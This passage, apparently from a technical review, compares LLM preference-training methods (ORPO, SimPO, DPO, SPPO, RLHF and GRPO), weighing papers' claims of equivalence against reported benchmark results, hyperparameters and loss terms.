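Gaikwad also leaves out one of the two terms in ORPO's loss when classifying it. One term compares the two responses, and the omitted one trains the model to imitate the preferred response, as in supervised fine-tuning. The omitted term probably helped on GSM8K, since ORPO's average of 53.89% is close to the 54.36% that Li reports for supervised fine-tuning alone. But it lowered chat performance when Gorbatovski and colleagues applied ORPO to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.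 The model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 24.1% without the term and 13.4% with it.

Length normalisation is a less likely cause of the gap, because the original versions of both methods average over tokens. It would matter if OxRL's version of ORPO used the probability of the whole response, p, instead. For a long response, p is tiny, so 1 − p would be almost 1 and ORPO's score would reduce to the total log-probability. SimPO and ORPO could then disagree about which of two responses scores higher when the responses differ in length.

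Hyperparameters probably explain much of SimPO's poor result. Li set β to 0.1 and SimPO's target to 0.5, a ratio of 5 between target and β. In the tuned experiments, the best ratio was between 0.05 and 0.8 wherever the paper gives one, and the best β was between 0.5 and 20. With tuning, and with ORPO's supervised term removed, the gap between the two methods almost disappears:

| Experiment | Test | ORPO | SimPO | ORPO's lead |
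|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 53.9% | 38.2% | +15.7 points |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 7 billion | GSM8K | 83.0% | 78.9% | +4.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 14 billion | GSM8K | 86.9% | 85.9% | +1.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.3% | 27.7% | +0.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.3% | 25.9% | −8.6 |

In the last row, from Yang and colleagues, SimPO is well ahead. This reversal may be due to ORPO's supervised term, if they included it. The models, data and sizes also differ between rows, so we can't isolate the cause from this table. A cleaner experiment would train ORPO and SimPO with and without the supervised term and tune all four versions on the same model.

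The comparison of DPO with SPPO is undecided at a tolerance of 1 or 2 points, because SPPO's 90% interval runs from about +0.5 to +5.1 points. But Li reports that SPPO's training loss rose to 84 while its accuracy stayed above DPO's. If the two losses were the same function, runs with the same data and settings would train almost identically. OxRL's version of SPPO must therefore be a different objective from its DPO, even if Gaikwad's simplified formula implies otherwise.

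### The condition for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent

The dispute about DPO and RLHF concerns the optimum, not trained models. The condition that Yang and colleagues set for the two methods to be equivalent amounts to a limit on how far the reference model may favour the worse response. Every preference pair must satisfy

log ref(preferred|x) − log ref(other|x) > −(true reward difference) / β

With β = 0.1 and a true reward difference of 0.3, the condition holds only if the preferred response's log-probability is at most 3 lower than the other's. In the earlier example of a bad reference model it was 5 lower, so the condition fails.

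Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favours the worse response in this case, and call that the correct trade-off between reward and staying near the reference model. They object that DPO only optimises for improvement over the reference model and can stop before it favours the better response. But with unlimited data the two methods still share an optimum, so both start to favour the worse response when the condition is met, and their results do not diverge there.

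This makes it a useful warning about the reference model. The condition always holds for pairs where the reference model already favours the preferred response, so a team only has to check the other pairs. To do that, the team needs an estimate of the true reward difference, which a reward model might provide.

Yang and colleagues' experiments compare DPO with a version that adds a required margin. The new version scores 32.6% on Arena-Hard, and DPO scores 28.9%. The 90% intervals do not overlap, which suggests that the margin helps on this benchmark. However, the main results include no PPO model, so they can't show whether DPO and RLHF produce different models when the condition fails.

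### GRPO and DPO

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others in its group, is DPO in another form. They make this argument for tasks with a checkable answer, where a right response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

Suppose m of the K responses in a group are right and n are wrong. Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives each right response a weight of √(n/m) and each wrong one a weight of −√(m/n). *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) works out the resulting update, ignoring PPO's limit on the size of each step:

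(√(mn) / K) × [average of ∇ log π over right responses − average of ∇ log π over wrong responses]

A DPO step also raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other one, with the update scaled by a positive weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* therefore calls the two methods equivalent "up to positive weighting". This is a much weaker claim than saying they have the same objective, because changing the weights can reverse the direction of the total update even if every weight stays positive.

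The weights in GRPO and DPO also behave differently. With four responses, GRPO multiplies the bracket by 0.43 if one is right, 0.5 if two are right and 0 if all four are right. So GRPO learns nothing from a prompt that the model always gets right, while DPO keeps training on its stored pair for that prompt.

Researchers disagree even about what Wu and colleagues showed. Li cites them as showing that GRPO and DPO are equivalent in theory, while Gaikwad cites them to support a proof that the methods differ. Both readings have some basis, because the direction of GRPO's update for a group resembles DPO's, but its size depends on the other responses in the group. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to where the responses come from, since GRPO generates new ones during training and DPO uses a fixed set.

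Their main experiments compare GRPO using groups of 2 responses with GRPO using groups of 16, and don't include DPO. The reasoning is that a group of two is the closest GRPO comes to a preference pair. Groups of 2 kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 and took 21% of the training time. Average accuracy over the five maths tests was 0.9 to 2.0 points lower with groups of 2 in four of the five combinations of model and training data, and 0.5 points higher in the fifth. The main results have no confidence intervals and no stated tolerance for how much accuracy may differ, so calling the two "comparable" is a judgement about whether the time saved is worth about a point of accuracy.

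Li trained models with both GRPO and DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant called SGRPO averaged 58.0% on GSM8K over three runs, and DPO averaged 49.1%. The 90% interval for the 8.9-point gap runs from about 7.7 to 10.1, which exceeds any reasonable tolerance for calling the methods equivalent. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was 1.5 points ahead, and on MATH the two were 0.08 points apart. Other versions of GRPO did far worse than SGRPO. One of them, GSPO, scored 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, though that score comes from a checkpoint after the first pass through the data.

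The 8.9-point gap is good evidence against swapping one method for the other in that setting. It is weaker evidence about the algebra, because SGRPO also trained on fresh responses, used an answer checker during training and took more than eight times the GPU time. OxRL includes a variant that Li labels "Online DPO", which scored 48.4%, but it probably didn't generate new responses as it trained, because the variants took only 14 to 27 minutes each on one GPU, compared with about 84 minutes on two for SGRPO. A direct test would train DPO and GRPO on fresh responses to the same prompts, with the same checker and the same number of responses, so that only the loss differed.
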